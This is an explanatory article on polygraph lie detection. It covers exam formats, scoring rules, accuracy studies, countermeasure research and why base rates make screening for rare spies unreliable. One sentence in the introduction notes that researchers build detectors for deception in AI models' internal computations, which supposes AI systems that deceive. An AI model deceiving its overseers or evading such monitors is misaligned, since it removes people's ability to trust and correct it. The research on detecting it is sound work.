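# Polygraph evidence, its restricted uses, and lie detection inside AI systems

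## What a polygraph examination is and how its results are judged

A polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. Skin conductance is how easily a weak electric current passes across the skin, and it rises with sweating. The method dates from the early twentieth century, when the psychologist William Marston and others reported that blood pressure rose when people lied. Police in the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan use it to investigate crimes, and security agencies use it to vet staff.

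Institutions disagree about how much to trust polygraph results. Most courts exclude them, and a US law of 1988 sharply limited employers' use of the test. Yet the US government tests thousands of job applicants and employees every year, many of whom will handle secrets, and most American police departments test their recruits. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the fullest scientific assessment, written by a committee of scientists at the request of the US Department of Energy. The committee found the most support for specific-incident tests, which concern one known event such as a theft. It rejected reliance on screening tests, which ask applicants or employees general questions when there is no known event to investigate, but agencies continued to use them. Researchers have since built detectors that look for deception in the internal computations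 of AI models, and their users must also decide how much weight to give a reading.

### What the instrument records

The examiner wraps a blood pressure cuff around the upper arm, fastens electrodes to two fingers or the palm, and straps sensors around the chest and abdomen to measure breathing. Early machines drew the signals with pens on a moving strip of paper, and examiners still call the record a chart.

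According to the National Research Council, practitioners claim that certain bodily reactions are stronger during deception than at other times, not that they measure deception directly. People differ greatly in how strongly they react to anything, so the size of a single reaction means little. Every format therefore compares a person's reactions to the relevant questions, which are about the matter under investigation, with their reactions to other questions.

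The oldest format, the relevant-irrelevant test, mixes relevant questions with neutral ones such as "Is today Friday?" Examiners usually judge the charts by overall impression. The National Research Council called the format unsuitable for scientific evaluation because it lacked a standard procedure, but the National Security Agency still used it for screening in 2003. The comparison question test replaces the neutral questions with ones meant to make even an honest person uneasy.

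### A theft case, from interview to verdict

Suppose that $900 disappears over a weekend from the cash box of a veterinary clinic. Dana, the bookkeeper, has a key. She denies taking the money and agrees to a test. The case is invented, but its format and scoring rules come from the National Center for Credibility Assessment's *Federal Examiner Handbook* (2006), the manual of the US Defense Department's polygraph school. (A preface to the 2011 reprint warns that a couple of the scoring criteria had gone out of date.)

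The examination starts with a pretest interview, which lasts from half an hour to more than two hours. The examiner explains the procedure, asks about Dana's health, hears her account and goes through every question with her. The examiner also gives a short demonstration, mainly to convince her that the machine works on her. Dana writes down a number, say 7, and then answers "no" as the examiner asks about each number from 4 to 9. The examiner then shows her the reaction at 7. To make sure of the outcome, some examiners use a stacked deck of cards so that they know the answer beforehand.

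The examiner also uses the interview to settle the comparison questions, which ask about small wrongs that almost everyone has committed. In the probable-lie version, the examiner introduces these questions in a way that pushes Dana to answer "no" anyway. In the directed-lie version, the examiner instructs her to give a false "no".

| Order | Type | Question | Scored against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant | Do people call you Dana? | Not scored |
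| 2 | Introductory | Will you tell the truth about the missing money? | Not scored |
| 3 | Outside worry | Do you trust me to keep to our list? | Not scored |
| 4 | Comparison | Before you joined the clinic, did you ever steal from a friend? | – |
| 5 | Relevant | Did you steal any of the missing money? | 4 and 6 |
| 6 | Comparison | Before you turned 25, did you ever steal anything? | – |
| 7 | Relevant | Did you steal any of it from the clinic's cash box? | 6 |
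| 8 | Outside worry | Are you afraid of a question on some other subject? | Not scored |
| 9 | Comparison | Before this year, did you ever cheat an employer? | – |
| 10 | Relevant | Do you know where any of the money is now? | 9 |

The examiner leaves 20 to 25 seconds between questions and normally asks the whole list three times, producing three charts. If Dana took the money, questions 5, 7 and 10 should trouble her most. If she did not, she can answer those three truthfully, and the theory predicts that 4, 6 and 9 will trouble her more.

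A scorer then compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a neighboring comparison question, separately for breathing, skin conductance and the cardiovascular tracing. The scorer gives each comparison a whole number from −3 to +3. The number is negative if the relevant question drew the stronger reaction, positive if the comparison question did, and zero if the scorer sees no difference. With three relevant questions, three tracings and three charts, the scorer assigns 27 numbers.

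Under the handbook's rules the result is "deception indicated" if any one relevant question adds up to −3 or lower, or if the grand total is −6 or lower. "No deception indicated" requires at least +1 on every relevant question and a grand total of at least +6. Anything else is "no opinion", or inconclusive in ordinary speech. Three possible outcomes for Dana:

| Question 5 | Question 7 | Question 10 | Total | Result |
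|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | Deceptive |
| +3 | +2 | +2 | +7 | Not deceptive |
| +4 | +4 | 0 | +8 | Inconclusive |

In the first row, the total is far from −6, but the score on question 5 is enough by itself for a deceptive result. If the scorer had marked one of the nine numbers behind question 5 a point higher, Dana's result would have been inconclusive. If every sign in that row were reversed, she would still not be cleared, because a truthful result has stricter requirements than a deceptive one.

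The National Research Council argues that these cut-offs are policy choices, not dictated by physiology, and its committee found little awareness of this among the agencies it visited. Individual scorers also apply their own cut-offs. In a 1981 experiment the committee describes, six experienced interpreters rated the charts of 15 people who had committed a mock crime and 15 who had not. If the same cut-off had been applied to all six interpreters' ratings, one would have wrongly flagged 27% of the innocent people and another 76%.

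After recording the charts, the examiner talks with Dana again. If she reacted to question 5, the examiner will tell her that she seems to have a problem with it and ask why. Perhaps she once borrowed from the cash box and put the money back. The examiner may reword the question and run it again, or may start interrogating her. A confession at this point, or before the first chart, is useful, but it does not by itself establish that the chart could be used to tell a lie from the truth.

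### Testing for recognition instead of deception

The concealed information test works on a different principle. In *How to Use the Concealed Information Test*, a guide for examiners, Krapohl, McCloughan and Senter classify it as a recognition test and call it the most researched and validated method available to examiners. They also acknowledge that the tests in common use are deception tests like the one Dana took.

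Suppose the thief found the clinic's money inside a glove, and the police have told nobody. The examiner asks Dana whether it was in an envelope, a tin, a glove, a book or a sock, and she says "no" or "I don't know" to each. To someone who was never there, the five items are equally plausible, so the glove has a one-in-five chance of drawing the strongest reaction. The chance that the correct item would draw the strongest reaction on five separate questions by luck is (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. The usual explanation for why a guilty person reacts most to the correct item is the orienting response, the involuntary attention people give to something that matters to them, such as their own name spoken across a noisy room. If so, recognition produces the reaction, and the person may not need to lie.

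Japan is the only country that uses the concealed information test widely in criminal investigations, and its police do not use the comparison question test. About 100 examiners handle some 5,000 cases a year, according to Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka's *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (2019). An examiner typically asks four to seven questions, each with four to six possible answers, and repeats each question three to five times, changing the order of the answers. Before each question, the examiner checks whether the person already knows the right answer or has a private reason to react to one of the answers. Someone who bought a watch last week may react to "watch" in a case of stolen jewelry, so the examiner will replace that answer or drop the question.

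Japanese examiners often judge each question separately instead of combining the results into a verdict of guilt. A suspect who recognizes the time and place of a burglary but not where the stolen ring had been may only have driven the car. Examiners also run a searching version, in which they do not know the answer. When a woman is missing, for example, they may go through a list of cities and watch for one that draws a different response. In both versions, the result serves mostly as an investigative lead and comes up in court in only a few cases a year.

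The test's main limitation is that it needs details that the culprit would have noticed and remembered and that nobody else has heard from the press, rumor or earlier questioning. It is therefore useless for ordinary screening, where there is no event to draw such details from.

### Three uses, and why general questions are harder to judge

Agencies use the polygraph to investigate specific incidents, screen current employees, and screen applicants. Each use involves different kinds of questions, and the National Research Council warns against treating the three uses as one problem.

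The question "Did you take the file home yesterday?" is specific enough that the examinee knows whether "no" is a lie, and an investigator may eventually find out. "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" is more ambiguous. One employee might remember carrying a classified report outside the secure area for a minute without wrapping it properly, and react to the question, while another who did the same never thinks of it. Either may believe that a truthful answer is a lie, or that a false one is true. The examiner has the same difficulty, because nobody has defined how serious a lapse must be for the honest answer to be "yes". Federal examiners use more cautious labels for screening results, "significant response" and "no significant response", but these labels don't show what the examinee was reacting to.

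The Department of Energy's program shows that a polygraph's measured accuracy depends on what the test is meant to detect. Of the first 2,000 people tested, 85 gave significant responses, admitted to minor infractions such as "pillow talk", and were cleared. Officials told the National Research Council's committee that the program was looking for serious breaches. By that standard, all 85 were false alarms, unless some of them were hiding something worse. Some of the program's representatives counted all 85 as successes, which makes sense only if the test was meant to detect any infraction. But the committee repeatedly heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction. If so, a test meant to detect any infraction had probably missed many of them among the people who passed. The committee saw no stable agreement, in any agency that used polygraph screening,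 on what the test was supposed to detect.

An agency screening applicants wants to know whether they will betray secrets in the future, but it can only ask about their past, which may include no such betrayal. Inferring a risk of spying from a lie about past drug use requires a theory connecting the two, and the committee found neither an explicit theory nor suitable evidence for one. The FBI told the committee that it might reject applicants because of their chart scores, but also because of what they admitted during the examination, information that contradicted their application forms, or behavior that looked like an attempt to beat the test.

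### The terms for judging a test

Suppose 100 people take a test about theft, all of them deny stealing, and 20 of them are lying.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the tested group that has done what the test looks for | 20 of 100 stole: 20% |
| Detection rate | Share of deceptive people whom the test flags | It flags 14 of the 20 liars: 70% |
| False-positive rate | Share of truthful people whom the test wrongly flags | It flags 20 of the 80 truthful people: 25% |
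| Accuracy index | Chance that a random liar scores as more deceptive than a random truthful person | 0.8: the liar scores as more deceptive in 8 pairs out of 10 |

An accuracy index of 0.5 means a test does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. The index is useful because the detection rate and the false-positive rate both change with the cut-off. The National Research Council gives three examples for a test with an index of 0.8. A lenient cut-off flags 50% of liars and 12% of truthful people, a balanced one flags 72.5% of liars and 27.5% of truthful people, and a suspicious one flags 88% of liars and 50% of truthful people. An agency that moves the cut-off on the same test reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

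The percentage of correct calls is a worse measure of accuracy. It changes with the cut-off and the base rate, and an examiner can raise it by calling the hard cases inconclusive and leaving them out of the count. In nine sets of results from the Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of "no opinion" calls ranged from 0 to 50%.

Validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. A polygraph test is valid if its scores go up when people lie and not when they are merely frightened. Utility refers to a test's useful effects, such as admissions or deterrence, which may not depend on its validity. For example, a window sticker advertising a burglar alarm that does not exist has no validity, but it may still deter burglars.

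### From a bodily reaction to a lie

To judge Dana's chart "deceptive", an examiner has to assume that lying raises her arousal, that arousal changes her body in the ways the instrument records, and that nothing else explains the difference between her reactions. The last assumption is weak, because the National Research Council found no bodily response unique to deception. Fear, anger, guilt, excitement and stress can all affect the tracings. The tracings also do not reliably move together, as they should if they all measured a single state of arousal. In some tasks, a person's heart rate and skin conductance move in opposite directions.

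Comparison questions correct for general nervousness, as polygraph examiners argue, but not for a fear of the relevant questions in particular. A nervous but truthful person should be nervous throughout the test, so comparing two of that person's reactions should cancel the nervousness out. But Dana has a key to the cash box and knows that her colleagues suspect her. She could lose her job over question 5 even if she is innocent, while question 6 is about something she may have pocketed as a teenager. The committee's example is a weapons scientist who hears "Have you committed espionage?" and then a question about ever having taken something that belonged to someone else. A loyal scientist may well react more to the first.

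Personal history can have the same effect, as when a relevant question brings back anger at an earlier false accusation. An examiner who expects guilt may also become colder or more insistent on the questions where a lie seems likely, and so help produce the expected reaction. The committee drew these possibilities largely from general psychology and found very little research on how often they spoil real tests. The size of the problem is therefore unknown, even though a test's results can end a career. The concealed information test avoids much of this problem because an innocent person cannot tell which answer is incriminating.

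There is also a problem of logic, which better sensors would not remove. Experiments begin with people who are known to be lying and count how many react. An examiner begins with a reaction and has to work back to the lie. The two probabilities are connected by Bayes' rule:

P(lie | reaction) = P(reaction | lie) × P(lie) / P(reaction)

The probability that a liar is flagged can differ greatly from the probability that a flagged person lied. In the group of 100 above, the test flagged 14 of the 20 liars, so the first probability was 70%. But it flagged 34 people altogether, so the second was 14 out of 34, or 41%. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy.

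## What the accuracy studies show

To measure a lie detector's accuracy, a researcher has to know who was lying, and in most real cases nobody can be sure. Some researchers tell volunteers to lie about a staged crime, but this differs in many ways from a real investigation. Others use real cases that were later solved, which may not resemble the unsolved ones. Every published figure for polygraph accuracy has one of these weaknesses.

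### The 1983 report to Congress

In 1983 the Reagan administration authorized federal agencies to require polygraph tests in leak investigations and to use them to screen employees with access to highly classified information. Agencies had already more than tripled their testing in a decade, to about 23,000 examinations in 1982. A House committee wanted to know whether research supported the plans. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, responded with *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983).

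Average accuracy in six earlier reviews ranged from 64% to 98%. The agency calculated its own rates from 10 field studies of real criminal cases and 14 laboratory studies, all on comparison question tests about specific incidents. In the table, the inconclusive share is 100% minus the agency's two published rates.

| Studies | Examinees | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
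| 10 field | Guilty | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 10 field | Innocent | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 14 laboratory | Guilty | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| 14 laboratory | Innocent | 58% | 14% | 28% |

The laboratory results look much worse, but mainly because scorers left more than a quarter of the cases undecided. The agency counted these as failures, since the test had not identified the person correctly. Without the undecided cases, the test caught about 86% of the guilty in the laboratory and 89% in the field, and it cleared about 80% of the innocent in both. The way a reviewer counts undecided cases can therefore change the polygraph's reported accuracy by 20 points.

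The Office of Technology Assessment declined to give one overall figure for the polygraph's validity because examiners, examinees, question formats and purposes varied too much. It found meaningful evidence only for investigations of specific crimes, where the test did better than chance but had error rates that "could be considered significant". It found four relevant studies of security screening, but all had serious flaws and none had tested the uses the administration proposed. The office concluded that research had not established the test's validity for screening.

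### How the National Research Council chose 57 studies

The Department of Energy began polygraph testing of employees in sensitive jobs in 1999. It later requested the 2003 review, asking the National Research Council to examine research on the polygraph's validity and reliability, "in particular for personnel security screening". A reliable test gives consistent results, whether or not they are right. The council released the review in October 2002, before publishing it as a book.

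The committee searched databases and wrote to federal agencies, polygraph websites and researchers on all sides of the controversy. It collected reports of 194 separate studies that compared polygraph readings with the truth. To qualify, a study had to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, establish the truth independently of the test, include both guilty and innocent people, and give enough data to calculate accuracy. The scorers had to work without knowing who was guilty. Experimenters also had to assign people to the guilty and innocent groups appropriately, for example at random.

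Staff passed 102 studies to the committee, and two members rated each one. According to the National Research Council, the committee then dropped more studies from its calculations. Some had averaged the scores of several examiners, which nobody does in practice. Some studies of the concealed information test had no innocent participants, and others had fewer than five people in one of the groups. That left 57 studies, 50 from laboratories and 7 from the field.

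Most of the 57 studies were still weak. On a five-point scale, only 18% scored in the top two grades for the soundness of their methods, and only 9% for their relevance to real polygraph testing. The National Research Council judged that few would have met the main US science funders' standard.

### The figures

The laboratory studies included 52 data sets with 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. Their median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the results were between 0.81 and 0.91. The seven field data sets, with 582 examinations, had a median of 0.89. The National Research Council could not distinguish the field median from the laboratory median because there were so few field studies.

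Results varied widely across studies. In studies where scorers wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, they correctly flagged between 43% and 100% of deceptive people. The committee found that sample size, study quality and source of funding explained little of this variation. Concealed information tests had a slightly higher median than comparison question tests (0.88 versus 0.85), but the difference may have been due to chance. Newer studies reported no better accuracy than older ones.

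An index of 0.86 does not mean that the test is right 86% of the time. Suppose the scores of liars and of truthful people form two bell curves of equal width, whose centers are *d* standard deviations apart. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then:

accuracy index = Φ(d/√2)

share of each group judged correctly, with the cut-off halfway between the curves = Φ(d/2)

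An index of 0.86 gives a *d* of about 1.53, and Φ(1.53/2) is about 0.78. So a test with the median laboratory index would correctly judge about 78% of liars and 78% of truthful people, and wrongly flag the other 22% of truthful people. The same formulas reproduce the council's figure of 72.5% for an index of 0.8.

The committee concluded that specific-incident tests can tell lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It limited this conclusion to people like those in the studies, who had no training in countermeasures.

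### Why the committee thought the figures too high

The committee believed that examiners do worse in practice than these figures, though it could not estimate how much worse. In a typical laboratory study, a volunteer commits a mock crime and soon afterward takes the test from a well-trained examiner with well-maintained equipment. The volunteer has little to lose by failing.

Polygraph examiners often argue that low-stakes experiments underestimate the polygraph's accuracy, because a real thief has more to fear from the relevant questions. But a real innocent suspect also has more to fear from them. Theory does not settle which effect is larger, and the only laboratory study with serious stakes was too small to settle it, so the committee relied on experience with medical tests. These usually perform worse in general use than in their first trials, where the patients are clear-cut cases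 and experts handle the samples.

In field studies, the examiner usually knows the evidence before the test begins. If that evidence points to the right conclusion, the examiner's expectation can push the chart toward the same conclusion, which makes the polygraph seem more accurate than it is. Researchers have people who know nothing about the case rescore the charts, but this cannot remove an influence that is already in the recording.

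Researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, which further distorts the results. Examiners press for a confession when someone fails the test, so guilty people who fail are more likely to confess than guilty people who pass. Those who pass and stay silent never enter the study. In an example from the National Research Council, two-thirds of 300 guilty suspects fail the test. Police obtain confessions from 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass, and the other cases stay unresolved.

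| | All guilty suspects | Those who confess and enter the study |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 200 | 60 |
| Pass the test | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 70 |
| Detection rate | 67% | 86% |

A researcher who sees only the 70 confirmed cases will report a detection rate of 86%, when the true rate is 67%. The same confession rates would make a worthless test look accurate. If the examiner tossed a coin to decide each result, 150 suspects would fail and 150 would pass. Of these, 45 who failed and 15 who passed would confess, so the detection rate would appear to be 75%. If police questioned only the people who failed, and nobody else confessed, it would appear to be 100%.

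The committee accepted confessions as evidence of guilt because it would otherwise have had almost no field studies. Most of those studies did not report whether the confession came during the polygraph examination or because of it. The field median of 0.89 is therefore poor evidence that the laboratory results apply in practice.

Better field research is possible, though expensive. The committee suggested sending trained actors to take polygraph tests as if they were job applicants, with some of them lying. Scorers could also compare the charts of spies caught by other means with those of randomly chosen colleagues, without knowing which were which. The committee found no field experiment on the polygraph's validity in the literature.

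The committee also worried that most of the research money came from agencies that use the polygraph. The Defense Department's polygraph institute both sponsored studies and trained examiners. Members heard allegations, which they did not investigate, that agencies had suppressed findings and removed researchers from their posts. Two agencies did not supply unclassified reports that the committee had requested. A rough comparison found little difference between studies with different funding sources, but it could not include unreleased results.

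### Studies of screening

Only four of the 57 studies simulated screening. Some participants committed a staged offense, and examiners then asked the kind of general questions agencies use. The best result came from a Defense Department study of the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, the format the Department of Energy used on its employees. In that study, the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, with a detection rate of about 85% and a false-positive rate of about 22%.

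The study's procedure made that result look better than it was. The researchers had told deceptive participants to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them. If a flagged participant did not confess, the examiner knew it was a false alarm and could look for another cause of the reaction. If the examiner found one, the researchers could remove that person from the study, but nobody looked for reasons to remove the liars the test had caught.

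The other three simulations were less favorable. Two were small pilot studies of applicant screening, and their accuracy was in the bottom quarter of the results the National Research Council calculated. The third was a set of three experiments from 1989, and in one of them examiners missed 66% of the guilty.

In several screening experiments, examiners who could tell that a person was lying could not reliably tell which answer was the lie, although other studies had better results. Examiners normally follow up on the question that drew the reaction, so a spy pressed on the wrong question may satisfy the examiner by admitting to something minor and go undetected.

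The only study of a real screening program covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. Examiners asked about past convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. The accuracy index was 0.81, again in the bottom quarter. The study fell short of the committee's minimum standards and is not among the 57. Its examiners judged the charts by overall impression, so other examiners might get different results. It also provides little evidence about detecting spies, since an applicant who hides a bankruptcy has far less at stake and no foreign agency to help prepare for the test.

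The committee concluded that screening tests are almost certainly less accurate than specific-incident tests, and that even an accuracy index of 0.90 would be far too low for finding a few spies among thousands of employees.

### Countermeasures

In laboratory studies, mostly by the psychologist Charles Honts and colleagues, brief training in countermeasures made deceptive participants substantially harder to detect. The National Research Council was concerned by this, especially because spies may have a strong motive and the support of a foreign intelligence service. It warned that if countermeasures work for such people, they could seriously undermine any value the test has for security screening.

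The evidence on countermeasures had large gaps. All the studies used mock crimes, and most of the support for a large effect came from one group of researchers. The committee found no research on highly motivated people with extensive training, who matter most to a security agency. In most of the experiments, examiners were poor at spotting countermeasures, though they commonly claim they can, and nobody had studied whether training would help them. Several committee members and staff obtained security clearances to read secret research on the subject, but officials told them that no completed studies existed at that level of secrecy.

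Honest people may also try countermeasures because they fear a false alarm. In some experiments, this made innocent participants look more deceptive. Trying countermeasures can also be enough to get honest people rejected, at the FBI and elsewhere.

### The practitioners' case and the critics' reply

In 2007 the American Polygraph Association, a professional body for examiners, decided that from 2012 its members would have to use techniques with published evidence of accuracy, and it appointed a committee to find out which techniques qualified. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, pooled 38 studies with 3,723 examinations and reported in 2011 that 86.9% of verdicts were correct. That figure excludes the 12.8% of results that were inconclusive. When those are included, about 76% of examinations produced a correct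 verdict. Tests about a single issue were slightly more accurate than tests whose questions could have different true answers (89% against 85%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The association's committee left two techniques with reported accuracy above 99% out of its averages. It disclosed that their developers had led studies of their own techniques and taken part as examiners or scorers. For one technique, the data the committee first received included only cases that the scorers had judged correctly. Gougler and colleagues also acknowledged that relying on confessions can hide errors. One study in their sample used only cases confirmed by confession and reported almost perfect accuracy, much as one would expect from the example of the 300 suspects.

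The psychologists Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). They concluded that its quality had changed little since the council's review and that the error rate of the comparison question test was still unknown. They also accused the test's supporters of misrepresenting the council's review, which some had cited to support claims of at least 90% accuracy.

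Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, answered with an analysis of 138 data sets. Handler had served on the polygraph association's committee and worked for Converus, a lie-detection company. The three researchers included weaker studies to check whether the features that critics complain about change the results. Their main measure was the correlation between the truth and the verdict, with an inconclusive result counted as halfway between "truthful" and "deceptive". The average correlation was 0.69, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If half the examinees are guilty, errors are equally common in both groups and no result is inconclusive, a correlation of 0.69 means that about 85% of verdicts are correct.

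Researchers disagree mainly about whether experiments predict the polygraph's accuracy in real cases. Critics doubt that a volunteer with little to lose can stand in for a suspect who may go to prison. Honts and colleagues found that accuracy rose with participants' motivation, and they detected no sign that unfavorable studies had gone unpublished. They concluded that experimental results apply to real cases. They also objected that Iacono and Ben-Shakhar had treated as evidence a thought experiment in which a test no better than chance appears highly accurate.

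The finding about motivation counts against a simple claim that higher stakes ruin the test, but researchers cannot offer incentives that match an innocent person's fear of conviction. Selecting cases by confession distorts the results whenever guilty people who fail confess more often than guilty people who pass, which is likely wherever examiners interrogate those who fail. Adding more studies that select cases this way does not correct the average. Honts and colleagues themselves discuss the limits of field research and problems in the profession that lower accuracy in practice.

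The critics are also right that supporters have misread the 2003 review. Honts and colleagues list it among reviews that generally estimated accuracy at over 85%, but the council's 0.86 was an accuracy index. It corresponds to about 78% correct verdicts at a balanced cut-off, and the council's committee thought even that was too high.

Supporters have a better argument when they compare the polygraph with unaided judgment. People who try to spot lies without a machine are right about 54% of the time, according to Honts and colleagues, and police officers do no better. The polygraph is clearly more accurate than that in experiments. But investigators also have witnesses, records and physical evidence, and the National Research Council found essentially no research on how much the polygraph adds to other methods.

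### Questions for any new lie detector

The committee expected entrepreneurs to offer agencies many new techniques for detecting deception, and expected many of them to be oversold. It advised agencies to get an independent scientific evaluation before relying on any of them. Good results from one particular group of people would not be enough. In shortened form, these are the questions that the National Research Council proposed:

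1. Is there a plausible mechanism behind the technique that fits what scientists already know about the body, the brain and behavior?
2. Does deception, or recognition, reliably cause a change in people, and does the technique measure that change?
3. How does the state of mind produce the thing that the technique measures?
4. Does the technique use the best procedure for measuring that state?
5. How could a truthful answer cause a false alarm, and do practitioners have a reasonable way of dealing with this?
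6. How could a lie go undetected, including through countermeasures, and is there a reasonable defense?
7. Does the technique work in the same way for all kinds of people and situations?
8. How do the setting and the contact between examiner and examinee affect the readings?
9. Could a different explanation account for the results, and which explanation does the evidence favor?

The polygraph does badly on several of these. The committee called the polygraph's theoretical rationale "quite weak" and found no serious effort to test whether its scores reflect deception rather than some other state.

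The committee also described how to design a good accuracy study. Researchers should assign people at random to lie or tell the truth, and the examiners and scorers should not know who is lying. The results should include everyone tested, not only those who were easy to classify, and should give detection and false-positive rates at several cut-offs. A scoring system has to perform well on people other than those used to develop it. For the polygraph, the committee suggested giving some people a sham test, in which neither the examiner nor the examinee knows that the readings may be fake. The difference between the real and sham results would show how much the measurements contribute.

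## Why one test can help in a single case and fail in mass screening

A test's accuracy is not enough to decide whether an agency should use it, because the meaning of a failed test also depends on the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty. In a criminal case, half the suspects who take a test may be guilty, but very few employees of a weapons laboratory are spies. The National Research Council illustrated the difference with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which matches the best screening simulation and is higher than the committee expected in practice.

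### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee worked out the results for three cut-offs. The two percentage columns follow from its counts.

| Cut-off | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Middle | 5 | 340 | 5 | 1.4% | 0.05% |
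| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% | 0.08% |

With the suspicious cut-off, 1,606 people fail, of whom 1,598 are loyal and eight are spies. Someone who fails therefore has about a 0.5% chance of being a spy, up from 0.1% before the test. The polygraph cannot show which eight are the spies, so the agency must either investigate about 200 loyal employees for each spy or interrupt their careers on very weak evidence.

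With the lenient cut-off, nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. Passing therefore lowers a person's chance of being a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. The lenient test gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of employees, but an agency that tested nobody and declared everyone loyal would be right about 99.9% of them.

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph offered the Department of Energy "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats.

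### How to derive the numbers

The committee modeled the scores as two equally wide bell curves. An accuracy index of 0.90 then puts their centers about 1.81 standard deviations apart, since Φ(1.81/√2) ≈ 0.90. Higher scores here mean stronger signs of deception, and everyone above the cut-off fails.

To catch 80% of the spies, the agency must place the cut-off 0.84 standard deviations below the center of the spies' curve, because 80% of any bell curve lies above that point. Measured from the center of the loyal employees' curve, the cut-off is at 1.81 − 0.84 = 0.97. The part of the loyal curve above that point is the false-positive rate:

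1 − Φ(0.97) ≈ 0.166

The committee's table appears to round this down to 16%, and 16% of 9,990 loyal employees is 1,598. The lenient cut-off catches 20% of the spies, so it lies 0.84 standard deviations above the center of the spies' curve and 2.65 above the center of the loyal employees' curve. About 0.4% of loyal employees, or 40 people, score higher than that.

Bayes' rule converts these rates into the chance that someone who fails the suspicious test is a spy:

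P(spy | fails) = (0.80 × 0.001) / (0.80 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005

The top of the fraction is the share of the workforce who are spies and fail the test, or 0.08%. The bottom is that share plus the loyal employees who fail, about 16% of the workforce. Because so few employees are spies, they are a tiny part of the group that fails, even though the test catches most of them.

The same rule gives the meaning of a pass. With the lenient cut-off, 80% of spies and about 99.6% of loyal employees pass:

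P(spy | passes) = (0.80 × 0.001) / (0.80 × 0.001 + 0.996 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0008

Spies pass nearly as often as loyal employees do, so a pass barely distinguishes them.

### The same test in Dana's case

Suppose that the other evidence makes Dana, the bookkeeper with a key to the cash box, as likely guilty as not. She takes a test with the same detection rate of 80% and the same false-positive rate of 16%, and fails:

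P(guilty | fails) = (0.80 × 0.5) / (0.80 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83

The committee's table has a matching group of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Of the 4,800 who fail, 4,000 are guilty. A pass would lower Dana's chance of guilt from 50% to 19%.

The test provides equally strong evidence in both settings. A liar is five times as likely to fail as a truthful person (80% against 16%), so a failed test multiplies the odds that the person is lying by five. Dana's odds rise from 1:1 to 5:1, and an employee's rise from 1:999 to 5:999.

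The starting probability can be low even when an incident is known to have happened. If five people had keys and nothing else pointed to any of them, each would start at 20%, and a failed test would raise that to 56%. Even when a failed test raises the probability of guilt to 83%, about one in six people who fail is innocent. Dana's failed test is therefore a good reason to investigate Dana more closely, but it doesn't justify ruling out everyone else.

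The contrast also holds for a less accurate test. The National Research Council considered one with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a cut-off that catches half the liars. If a suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty before the test, failing it raises that chance to 81%. In a group with one spy per 1,000 employees, someone who fails has only a 0.4% chance of being a spy.

### What the calculation assumes

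Using the same rates for Dana and for the employees assumes that the test is equally accurate in both settings. The National Research Council committee doubted this, partly because general questions are ambiguous. It also pointed out that relevant questions in screening resemble comparison questions, since both ask about broad types of past conduct, which could make the reactions harder to tell apart. If screening is less accurate, the real contrast between the two settings is larger than the calculation suggests. With an accuracy index of 0.80, for example, catching eight of the ten spies would mean flagging about 3,600 loyal employees.

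The calculation also assumes that nobody uses countermeasures, which could let more spies pass. The committee chose bell curves of equal width for simplicity and warned readers not to take the exact results literally. It did not expect other plausible curve shapes to change the results' order of magnitude.

Nobody knows how many spies work in an agency. The committee argued that even if there were ten times as many serious threats as the press had reported, they would almost certainly make up far less than 1% of staff. If only one employee in 10,000 is a spy, the suspicious cut-off flags about 2,000 loyal employees for each spy it catches.

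The 83% figure for Dana rests on a weak assumption, that the test adds information separate from the other evidence. If that evidence shaped the examiner's expectations, and those expectations affected the chart, an investigator who combines the test result with the other evidence is counting some of that evidence twice, and 83% is too high.

### The cut-offs that agencies chose

In 2003 several agencies appeared to be using lenient cut-offs. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3%, had produced significant responses or substantive information. After learning that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, had spied for years, the bureau tested about 700 of its staff, and fewer than 1% had results it could not resolve. The National Research Council calculated what share of spies such programs would catch if nearly all their positive results were false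 alarms.

| Accuracy index | Spies caught if 3% of examinees fail | Spies caught if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 14% | 7% |

The committee asked what would have happened if Hanssen had taken tests like the FBI's three times during 15 years of spying. Assuming an index of 0.80 and independent results, his chance of failing at least once would have been 1 − 0.87³, or about 34%. Even if he had failed, he would have been one of many who did, nearly all of them loyal.

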